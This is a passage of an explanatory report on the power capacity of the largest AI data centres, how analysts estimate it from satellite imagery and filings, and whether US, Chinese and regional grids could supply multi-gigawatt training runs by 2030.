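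| Starting point of 150 MW | 2.6 times | 17 GW |
| Same growth, one year later (start of 2031) | 2.6 times | 23 GW |

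## How large are AI data centres now, and what is planned by 2030?

The largest AI data centre in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, which tracks 99 AI sites, estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw 1,246 MW, up from the 946 MW Epoch listed in early November. That is more than EPRI's growth rates imply for the largest training run at the end of 2026. But the largest site under construction would have about 2.3 GW of computing equipment in 2028, while EPRI's range for the largest run in 2030 starts at 4 GW.

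### The largest sites

Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, the power capacity of their servers, storage and network equipment. It estimates a whole site's draw at full load by multiplying IT power by a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), usually 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Colossus 2 would therefore draw about 1.7 GW, and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, about 1.2 GW.

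The company that owns a data centre's chips is often not the one that trains models on them. Amazon runs New Carlisle for Anthropic, and Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Stargate Abilene in Texas. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns both Colossus sites, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of the older site's computing capacity.

The table gives IT power in megawatts. Most of the earlier dates are Epoch AI's forecasts as of April to June 2026, since few companies promise a date for a whole site. The exception is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. The head of the emirate's sovereign wealth fund promised its first 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

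| Site | Chip owner | Running | Planned | Earlier date for completion | Date now expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 | – | early 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,925 | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 824 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 1,022 | October 2026 | July 2028 |
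| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 636 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | unknown | 473 | 473 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 2,263 | – | May 2028 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 340 | 340 | – | complete |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 2,064 | January 2028 | end of 2029 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | G42 | – | 200 of 1,000 | third quarter of 2026 | December 2026 |

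Several of the "running" figures include buildings that nobody has confirmed are in use. At Abilene, Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts the last two as running from 1 November, because Building 8 in March looked about as far along as Building 3 had seven months before it opened. The start date for the last 127 MW at New Carlisle is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases it on how buildings there tend to start operating about five months after the roof is finished, and adds four months for unfinished cooling equipment.

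The largest operating site outside the United States in Epoch AI's data appears to be Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* does not identify who owns or uses the site's chips.

Chinese sites are smaller, and their chips need more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with 221 MW running and 700 MW expected in the third quarter of 2027. Its Huawei chips together match the peak 8-bit speed of 108,000 H100s, using about 2,050 W of IT power per H100 equivalent, compared with 845 W at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives similar efficiency for a 170 MW site nearby. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* implies about 5,300 W per H100 equivalent at Alibaba's 169 MW site in Hebei province, because the site appears to use Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced computing speed made for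 the Chinese market. A training run of a given size would draw at least twice as much power at any of these sites as at Colossus 2.

### How outsiders measure a site

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. At most large AI sites this equipment stands around the buildings or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts count the units and their fans, estimate the capacity of each unit from manufacturers' specifications, and then calculate:

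**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 MW.

The method gives badly wrong estimates if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building that it now puts at 369 MW. Epoch AI also cannot apply the method to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external cooling.

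Chip counts are more reliable when a company discloses them. SpaceX's filing for its share offering lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets the 210 MW as power for the servers alone. Adding 14% for the other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, which is consistent with the cooling equipment visible at the time.

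Permits and utility filings reveal more about plans. Air-quality permits list a site's backup diesel generators, whose combined capacity often matches its peak load, although the largest sites increasingly have less backup. Filings with grid operators record expected demand, which can be far above actual use. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in 2026 at Mount Pleasant, the site of Fairwater Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that 369 MW of IT power is running there and that a second building will double this in February 2027.

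Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power needed per building at Abilene, including cooling, based on substations, cooling units, gas turbines, chip numbers and other evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, or nearly 1.2 GW for all eight buildings. Across all sites, it expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 MW, so it may not be larger than New Carlisle.

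Satellite images are also poor at showing whether a finished building is in use. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus as the world's largest site by computing capacity, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s running since late May. Meta had housed many of the chips in weatherproof tents to save time. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed hot roof vents on only four of the six tents in one group, and the power plant beside them was running at 69% of capacity. Another twelve tents looked complete but had no power yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 H100 equivalents for May and 536,000 for the end of August.

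### From announcement to working chips

A data centre can be announced, under construction, energised (connected to a working power supply) or filled with chips. Only a site filled with chips can train a model, but companies and journalists often quote the capacity planned for the whole project.

Announced capacity is the least certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* finds that construction has begun across the United States for Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, and that there is still time to finish it by 2029. But OpenAI has pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Lordstown, which has another Stargate site, has banned future data centres. Goldman's *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* (2026) reports that Meta has bought 1,400 acres next to Hyperion's original 2,250. The purchase gives Meta room to expand but no additional electricity.

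Construction can also finish long before a site has power. By September 2026, three of Hyperion's nine buildings were complete and most of the others were well advanced, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that none of them will run before the end of 2028. The site still needs gas turbines, which the utility Entergy Louisiana plans to bring online in 2028 and 2029. At Stargate Shackelford, 20 km from Abilene, OpenAI and Oracle plan 1,400 MW, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that no computing equipment was running there in July 2026.

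Filling a powered building with chips also takes months. Oracle delivered the first racks to Abilene's Building 1 in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that all of the building's roughly 50,000 chips were running by late September.

Companies have called data centres "fully operational" when only part of the planned site was running. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) applies the term to New Carlisle in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were running. Microsoft used the same words for Fairwater Wisconsin in June 2026, when, by Epoch AI's estimate, the site had one building and 16% of its planned IT power. w.media's *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) also quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the site the home of "the world's most powerful supercomputer". Epoch AI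 estimates that the site had well under half the computing capacity of Colossus 2 at the time.

### How late the sites are

Most delays to individual buildings have lasted only months. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that in April 2026 the expected date for the last two Abilene buildings moved from July to November, after an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW was running. The expected date for the newest buildings at New Carlisle slipped from June to October. Stargate UAE's first phase was also running late as of June, and Epoch AI then expected it in December.

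Meta's sites have slipped further because they depend on new power plants. In June, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million H100 equivalents in October 2026, but it now expects this in July 2027. It also expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, but now forecasts 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million a year later, which puts the site at least a year behind. Part of the change may reflect better information rather than new problems at the sites, since Epoch AI now bases the dates on the utility's schedule.

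Some projects have stayed on schedule. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100 equivalents in mid-June 2026, two weeks before Epoch AI's forecast and less than 16 months after workers began clearing land next to an existing building. The second half of Fairwater Atlanta also opened in June as expected, taking the site from 321 to 636 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

### Does the record match the trend?

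On EPRI's trend of 2.2–2.9 times growth a year, the largest training run would draw 0.4–0.7 GW at the end of 2026. The power of the largest sites has grown at a similar pace. Colossus 1 had 139 MW of IT power in September 2024 and 278 MW in February 2025. Growth to Colossus 2's 1,246 MW in November 2026 is 2.7 times a year measured from September 2024, or 2.3 times a year from February 2025.

Including cooling, Colossus 2 can draw 2.5 to 4.5 times the power that the trend implies for a single training run. Power at the largest sites has therefore not kept training runs below the trend so far.

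The same comparison works for training compute, where the trend since Grok 4 gives nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run by December 2026. In June, the chips at Colossus 2 had a combined peak speed of 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit FLOP per second. At a utilisation of 35%, they could do the following in 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

**2.2 × 10²¹ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP**

A training run on the trend would have used a little over half of the site for 100 days and drawn roughly 750 MW. The site had enough power for such a run, but no developer has disclosed one.

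### Why a run is smaller than its site

Most sites are used for several jobs at once. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor. Many chips answer users' requests (inference) instead of training models. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, a group of Amazon sites in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi. The project has a million Trainium2 chips, and most of them were being used for inference in October 2025, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025).

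The chips at one site may not all be able to work on the same training run either. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a fast network links them. Meta's Prometheus combines the company's own buildings, tents and rented space spread along a business park. Colossus 1 has three types of Nvidia chip. The chips in a training run work in step, so the faster ones would have to wait for the slower ones unless the developer gave them more of the work.

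If a model was released in December 2026 after 100 days of training, the run would have started by early September, when Abilene had at most 618 MW of its 824 MW. The developer would probably have planned the run around the chips it had then. Even a site devoted to one run would seldom draw its full rated power, because average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

The size of a data centre limits only training runs confined to it, so a developer that can link several could train a larger model than any one of them could support.

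### What the plans add up to

The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. They hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be from 30% to 79%. If the remaining capacity uses as much power per unit of computing, the world total is about 34 GW of IT power.

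The International Energy Agency (IEA) also tracks construction by satellite. It found that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for data centres designed specifically for AI, had more than tripled in 18 months. That means capacity grew by a factor of at least 2.1 a year, close to the growth rate of the largest single sites.

No site in Epoch AI's list of the largest planned data centres comes close to 4 GW. Including cooling, the 2,263 MW planned for Fairwater Wisconsin would be about 2.7–3.2 GW, and Hyperion's 2,064 MW about 2.5–2.9 GW. Either would be enough for a training run near 1.9 GW, the lower end of EPRI's range for the start of 2029, but not for the 4 GW needed a year later.

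Larger sites may still appear, because Epoch AI lists planned data centres only after construction has started and seldom covers more than two or three years ahead. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. At that speed, a site started in early 2028 could be operating by 2030. Hyperion will take about five years to reach full power, since Meta began clearing land in December 2024 and the site will not have all its power until the end of 2029. A 4 GW site on the same schedule would have needed to break ground by early 2025 to be ready in 2030.

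## How does a multi-gigawatt run compare with national electricity supply?

A training run of 4–16 GW would need more power than any data centre now under construction, but only 0.3–1.2% of US installed capacity, or 0.8–3.2% of average US output. It would take a much larger share of a single regional grid, where it would also compete with the rest of the AI industry for new supply.

### Four measures of US supply

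Installed capacity is the combined maximum output of all power plants. In the United States, it was 1,281 GW at the end of 2025, counting plants of at least 1 MW, according to *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

Average output is much lower than installed capacity, because solar panels produce nothing at night and some gas plants run only on the hottest days. US plants generated 4,429 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. Spread over the year's 8,760 hours, that is an average of 506 GW, or about 40% of capacity. The average in 2023 was 477 GW, according to Epoch AI.

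Peak demand lies between the two. EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* puts the record for the 48 contiguous states at 759 GW, on 29 July 2025. Demand may have gone higher in the summer of 2026. Edison Electric Institute (2026), the utilities' trade association, reports that output in the week to 4 July was the highest ever for a week, averaging 601 GW.

Firm capacity, the part that grid operators can count on when demand is highest, is the hardest to estimate. Leaving out all wind and solar gives a rough estimate of about 980 GW. The true figure could be lower because gas plants break down and batteries run empty, but solar power often helps at summer peaks. *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record, exceeding 91 GW* (Mey, 2026) reports that solar met 32% of Texas's record demand at 6 p.m. on 22 July 2026.

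| Measure of US supply or demand | GW | 4 GW run | 16 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, end of 2025 | 1,281 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Installed capacity without wind and solar | about 980 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Peak demand, July 2025 | 759 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Average output, 2025 | 506 | 0.8% | 3.2% |

The last row overstates the run's share because it compares a rated peak with an average. If the run averaged 76% of its rating, the highest average in the server measurements by Newkirk and colleagues, it would draw 3–12 GW, or 0.6–2.4% of average output. Over 200 days it would use 15–58 TWh, or 0.3–1.3% of a year's generation. The rated figure is better compared with peak demand.

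These shares also assume that the run could draw on existing supply, most of which already serves other customers. The run is much larger relative to growth in supply. In its electricity forecast, the IEA expects annual US demand to rise by more than 420 TWh by 2030, or 48 GW on average. A 4 GW run would take about 6% of that growth, and a 16 GW run about a quarter.

U.S. power companies are adding capacity quickly, but little of it can run around the clock. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that the companies added 53 GW in 2025 and planned 86 GW for 2026. Solar, batteries and wind make up 93% of the 2026 plans, leaving about 6 GW from all other sources.

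### Power plants and regional grids

The largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee dam in Washington State, has a capacity of 6.8 GW. A 4 GW run would take more than half of its full output, and a 16 GW run would need more than two such dams. When Epoch AI made its 2024 estimate, at least 27 US plants exceeded 2.5 GW, but few were recent. The newest plants above 3 GW took about five years to build.

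A run at a single site would usually depend on one regional grid.

| Grid | Peak demand | 4 GW run | 16 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion zone (mostly Virginia), winter 2025–26 | 25.4 GW | 16% | 63% |
| New York State, July 2026 | 31 GW | 13% | 52% |
| Texas (ERCOT), July 2026 | 91.1 GW | 4.4% | 18% |
| PJM (13 states and Washington, D.C.), July 2026 | 168 GW | 2.4% | 9.5% |

Texas has the fastest-growing demand of the large grids often considered for AI sites, but its record peak demand rose only 5.6 GW between August 2023 and 2026. A single 4 GW training run would add about 70% as much demand as those three years of growth.

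PJM is nearly twice as large, but it had almost no power to spare during the heat wave of July 2026. Micek (2026) reports that it used every available generator on 2 July, while breakdowns kept more than 18 GW of plants out of service. About 3.3 GW came from units running beyond the limits in their environmental permits. The 168 GW in the table estimates what demand would have been if PJM had not paid customers to cut about 6 GW. Metered demand was 162 GW (Storrow 2026, *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*). Another 4 GW that evening, only 2.4% of the peak, would probably have required more imports or deeper cuts.

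Northern Virginia, which is part of PJM, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Most of them buy power from the utility Dominion Energy. Blackwell (2026), who runs Dominion's data-centre business, puts their combined peak demand at 4 GW in 2025. One run at the bottom of the forecast range would draw as much as all of them. According to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026), peak demand across Dominion's whole zone has risen 45% in six winters, largely because of data centres.

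National totals therefore cannot show whether a particular site can get power, which depends on the plants, lines and substations around it.

### Demand from the whole AI industry

A frontier run uses only part of the AI industry's power. EPRI's August 2025 white paper estimated that AI data centres had a capacity of about 10 GW worldwide, half of it in the United States. It estimated that US capacity could exceed 50 GW by 2030, equal to about 4% of the country's current installed generating capacity. Estimates for 2030 ranged from 30 to 70 GW, depending on the method. The 30 GW estimate assumes that investment in AI grows only 5% a year, while the 70 GW estimate assumes that chip production grows 70% a year.

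EPRI's starting point now looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Some of the difference is growth during 2025, and the rest comes from Epoch's method, which assumes that every chip sold is running at full power. If half of the 30 GW is in the United States, capacity there would have to grow 35% a year to reach 50 GW at the start of 2030. The 64% rate that EPRI derived from recent chip sales would bring it to 108 GW.

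The IEA is more cautious, expecting the electricity use of all data centres to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. That is an increase in average power from 55 to 108 GW. It expects use at AI-focused sites to triple over the same period, growing 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and other equipment make a faster rise less likely before 2030, though it considers one possible afterwards.

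US forecasts differ by more than a factor of two:

| Estimate for all US data centres in 2030 | Electricity use | Average power | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 649 TWh (521–843) | 74 GW (59–96) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI, 2026 | 380–790 TWh | 43–90 GW | 9–17% |
| Implied by the IEA | about 410 TWh | 47 GW | about 8% |

The Berkeley Lab estimate (Smith et al.) is based on the equipment that data centres are expected to buy. *Powering Intelligence*, a newer forecast from EPRI (Blanford, Wilson et al., 2026), is based on construction projects and includes cryptocurrency mining. Its middle scenario assumes that developers finish everything under construction, 75% of projects in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. Data centres would then use 13% of US electricity.

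The IEA attributes half of its forecast growth in US electricity demand to data centres, and the IEA figure in the table adds that half to data centres' present use. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, puts present use at about 4.5% of US electricity, or 200 TWh. Berkeley Lab's main estimate is therefore about 450 TWh above today's level, which is more than the growth in demand the IEA forecasts for the entire US economy.

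The percentages are not directly comparable either, because they imply different totals for national electricity use in 2030. The implied total is about 5,500 TWh for Berkeley Lab and about 4,650 TWh for EPRI's high scenario. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would be 14% of EPRI's total, instead of 11.8%.

Announced projects are a poor guide to these totals. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) calculates that the planned giant sites would use a third of North America's electricity if developers built them all and ran them at full capacity, but it considers only 25% of that planned power realistic.

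### Why gigawatts and terawatt-hours get confused

A steady demand of one gigawatt amounts to 8.76 TWh over a year. This conversion works only for average demand, and a forecast in gigawatts may instead refer to installed equipment, contracted power or peak demand.

In EPRI's high scenario for 2030, Blanford and colleagues put "nominal IT capacity" at 132 GW, which would use 1,156 TWh if it ran at full power all year. They forecast actual use well below that, at 790 TWh, and slides from EPRI (2026) give the same scenario as 94 GW. The researchers warn against reading announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand, because sites fill up gradually and may have their own power sources.

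The gap is even larger for Dominion, whose contracts totaled 47 GW in July 2025, while Blackwell forecasts only 16.6 GW of demand by 2046. About 30 GW was for engineering studies, which do not oblige the customer to build anything. Another 7.1 GW was for sites whose connections were under construction, and 9.8 GW was for customers already connected.

Even the connected customers reached a peak of only 4 GW, or 41% of what they had contracted. Their average demand is about 90% of their peak, according to Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*. One gigawatt of contracts therefore corresponds to:

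**1 GW × 0.41 × 0.90 × 8,760 hours = 3.2 TWh a year**

The simple conversion would give 8.76 TWh. As new sites fill with servers, the true figure should rise.

Mistaking contracts for demand can make a shortage look much worse. After the July heat wave, Storrow quoted Mark Christie, a former federal energy regulator, as saying that PJM would come nowhere near meeting demand if it had to serve an extra 70 GW. That is the amount of data-centre load that Dominion was trying to connect. If the ratio of forecast demand to contracts stayed the same, those requests would lead to about 25 GW of demand, spread over two decades, which PJM would still struggle to supply.

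A training cluster in the middle of a run works much closer to its limit than an ordinary data centre, so a 4 GW run could draw most of 4 GW for months. Server utilisation also has a large effect on national electricity use. In Berkeley Lab's model, higher utilisation and idle power for AI servers add 133 TWh to US use in 2030, while a larger number of AI chips adds only 15 TWh.

### How much capacity could one run use?

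In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much of the country's AI capacity one developer could gather for a single run in 2030. It expected US data-centre capacity to grow 15% a year, from 40 to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to ordinary computing and 30 GW to AI. The company with the most AI capacity might hold 33% of it and could devote 80% of its share to one run:

**30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 = 8 GW**

Uncertainty about present capacity and growth widened the range to 2–45 GW.

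Newer data suggest a larger total. EPRI's 50 GW still looks reasonable, because reaching it now requires slower growth than it did in 2025. If the estimated 15 GW of US capacity tripled, in line with the IEA's forecast for AI-focused electricity use, it would reach 45 GW. With Epoch AI's original shares, a total of 50 GW would allow a 13 GW training run.

The 33% figure is harder to check. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States will exceed 9 GW by 2029, which is about 18% of 50 GW. OpenAI also uses other sites, and the leading developers may take a growing share of the world's chips, so 33% is possible for the largest developer.

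The 80% share is probably too high. Epoch AI reasoned that a company could use new capacity for training first and for serving customers later. But OpenAI's projected compute spending for 2024 was $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, so all its training together accounted for half. Google reported in 2022 that training had used 40% of its machine-learning energy over the previous three years. These are averages over long periods, and a company could concentrate more of its chips on one run for a few months. Even so, half seems more realistic when paying customers need the rest.

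| Assumptions | US AI capacity | One developer's share | Part used for one run | Power for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 30 GW | 33% | 80% | 8 GW |
| Larger total | 50 GW | 33% | 80% | 13 GW |
| Larger total, half for the run | 50 GW | 33% | 50% | 8 GW |
| Stargate's US sites, half for the run | 50 GW | 18% | 50% | 4.5 GW |

The larger total and the smaller training share roughly cancel, which leaves the estimate near 8 GW. A 4 GW run fits every row, but a 16 GW run fits none because one developer would have to commit almost a third of all US AI capacity to it. The top of EPRI's forecast range therefore looks doubtful even if the country has enough electricity.

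A developer's capacity is also spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that 13 large US sites together had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, an average of just over 1% each. A developer would almost certainly have to link several sites to use 8 GW for one run.

### China and smaller countries

China has more than three times the installed generating capacity of the United States and is adding capacity much faster. It had 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, according to National Energy Administration figures reported in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That was 10.9% more than a year earlier. The increase of about 410 GW equals nearly a third of total US capacity.

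Installed capacity exaggerates China's lead, though. Wind and solar made up about three-quarters of the increase, and in the first ten months of the year the average plant generated only as much as it would in 2,406 hours at full power, or 33% of its maximum output. China uses only a little over twice as much electricity as the United States. The IEA puts Chinese demand in 2025 at more than 9,500 TWh, an average of about 1,080 GW.

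China's advantage is greatest in growth. The IEA expects China's electricity demand to rise by about 520 TWh a year until 2030, so China would add more in one year than the United States would in five. A 16 GW run averaging 12 GW would use about a fifth of one year's growth.

A run of 4–16 GW would use 0.4–1.5% of China's average electricity demand, half the US share. But China's large AI sites need at least twice as much power for the same training. At twice the power, the run would take 8–32 GW, or 0.7–3% of average demand, about the same share as in the United States.

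One multi-gigawatt run could rival a small country's electricity demand. Epoch AI puts peak demand at 19 GW in the Netherlands and 7 GW in New Zealand. A 4 GW run would equal 21% of the Dutch peak and 57% of New Zealand's, while a 16 GW run would need more than twice New Zealand's peak.

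## What decides how fast a grid can serve a gigawatt load?

A developer can build an AI data centre on empty land in under two years, but the grid often needs longer to supply it. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that companies typically want a gigawatt within two years. US power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years from grid connection request to commercial operation. Utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably, so a power shortage usually causes long connection delays rather than blackouts.

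### From request to power

Interconnection covers the studies, contracts and equipment that join a large load or a power plant to the grid. For a 1 GW data centre, it starts with an application to the local utility, giving the location, the peak load and how quickly the load will grow. Engineers then add the load to a computer model of the grid and check whether lines or transformers would overload or voltages fall too low, including after the failure of any one line or power plant. The studies produce a list of upgrades and their costs. Engineers also have to assume which earlier requests will go ahead, so they may need to redo the studies when another developer withdraws.

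PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed in November 2026 to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, has a faster procedure designed to take 90 days.

The site also needs a substation, where transformers bring the power down from transmission voltage. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* report of April 2025.

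The table assumes a one-year study and no orders for equipment until it ends.

| What the grid has to add | Time | Power for a request made in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substation only | 1 + 2.5 years | mid-2030 |
| Substation and a new transmission line | 1 + 4–8 years | end of 2031 to end of 2035 |
| New power plant, requested at the same time | 5 years | end of 2031 |

None of these would be in time for a model released at the start of 2030, which would need power for training by mid-2029. A developer can save time by paying for transformers before the studies end, or by choosing a site that already has strong lines nearby, such as a closed power plant. Otherwise, only sites already well into the process could support such a run from the grid.

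### Enough capacity at the peak

Even a finished connection is of little use if the region lacks enough power plants to meet peak demand. PJM pays plants in advance to be available at those times. In its auctions, it counts a plant's "unforced capacity", the part of its maximum output that PJM expects it to deliver when the system is under the most strain.

PJM (2026) announced that its July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement. The previous auction fell short by about 6,500 MW, and these were the first two region-wide shortfalls in PJM's history. PJM aims for enough capacity to limit supply failures to one event in ten years, but its reserve margin will be 14.7%, compared with a target of about 20%. PJM can still get through the year without cutting anyone off, but the risk of having to do so is higher.

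POWER Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* gives 0.94 as the ratio of required unforced capacity to forecast peak demand, so a new 1 GW load needs 940 MW of unforced capacity. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW in the July auction, after 774 MW and 2,668 MW in the two before it. The three auctions together added enough capacity for 4.2 GW of new load, slightly more than a single training run would need at the low end of the 2030 forecast range.

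Total capacity in the July auction rose by 3,733 MW, but mostly because PJM gave existing plants higher ratings, coal plants switched to gas, and some plants returned after missing the previous auction.

Price is not the main obstacle for a developer. At the auction's capped price of $325 per MW per day, capacity for a 1 GW site costs:

**940 MW × $325 × 365 days = $112 million a year**

Without the cap, the price would have been $555, or $190 million a year. Pilz and colleagues' estimate for the leading supercomputer of 2030 implies about $22 billion of hardware per gigawatt, so even the uncapped price would add less than 1% of the hardware cost each year.

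The cap does affect power plant builders. An analyst quoted in Utility Dive's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026) thinks new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be viable. PJM defends the cap by arguing that builders could not respond to a higher price in time, because it held the auction only 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years. Both points are plausible, since a higher price could bring more plants after 2030 without helping much before then.

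PJM planned an additional purchase, the "backstop", to fill the gap. It was due to accept offers from 30 September 2026, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives a new target date of 1 March 2027, so the disagreement over costs has already delayed new supply by five months.

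### The outlook beyond PJM

Reliability elsewhere is mixed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which monitors the grid and writes its reliability standards, published its latest winter assessment in November 2026. NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions but considers the supply outlook better than a year earlier, according to Skinner in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*. The main concern is getting fuel and power to where people need them. Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*, lists parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England where limits on pipelines and transmission lines could cause shortfalls in extreme weather.

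NERC identified no high-risk regions for summer 2026. Larson (2026) reports in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* that analysts regard this as a reprieve and expect pressure from data centres to return by 2030. In its 2025 long-term assessment, NERC projected that summer peak demand in North America would grow by more than 224 GW over ten years, 69% more than the growth it had projected a year earlier.

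Walton (2026) reports in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* that the state's grid operator expects to be about 225 MW short in 2033 and 1,850 MW short by 2036. Adding a gigawatt data centre that the forecast left out would multiply the 2033 shortage about fivefold. MISO's outlook, by contrast, has improved because planned generation is growing faster than demand, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. A developer that can choose between regions may therefore avoid the worst waits.

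### Are the demand forecasts inflated?

Much of the expected shortage comes from forecast demand from data centres that have not been built. A developer that wants one gigawatt may ask several utilities for it and build wherever it gets power first. Speculators also apply for connections to sites they plan to sell. In Texas, large-load requests passed 200 GW in late 2025, more than twice the state's record peak demand.

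The best evidence of inflated forecasts comes from PJM's backstop procurement. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimate that the purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If lower forecasts explain the entire change, utilities removed about 6.6 GW of expected peak demand for 2028.

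Overstated needs are another source of error. The IEA notes that data centres often start with a larger grid connection than they need, and the gap between contracts and demand at Dominion is consistent with this. In January, PJM (2026) told FERC that it was improving its forecasts by addressing duplicate requests, involving state regulators, and revising its assumptions about how fast sites fill up and how much of their capacity they use.

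However, a lower forecast for 2028 may only mean that projects are late. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50–60% of data-centre projects would probably miss the one-to-two-year schedule their developers want. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Data Centers and the US Grid* includes a NERC warning that connection delays make demand harder to forecast. A site that slips from 2028 to 2030 would ease the shortage in PJM's current auction but worsen the shortage in 2030, when the largest training runs may need several gigawatts.

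Proposed supply is no more certain than proposed demand. Developers submitted 811 power projects, totalling about 220 GW, in PJM's latest round of connection requests, but only 525 MW of new capacity cleared the July auction.

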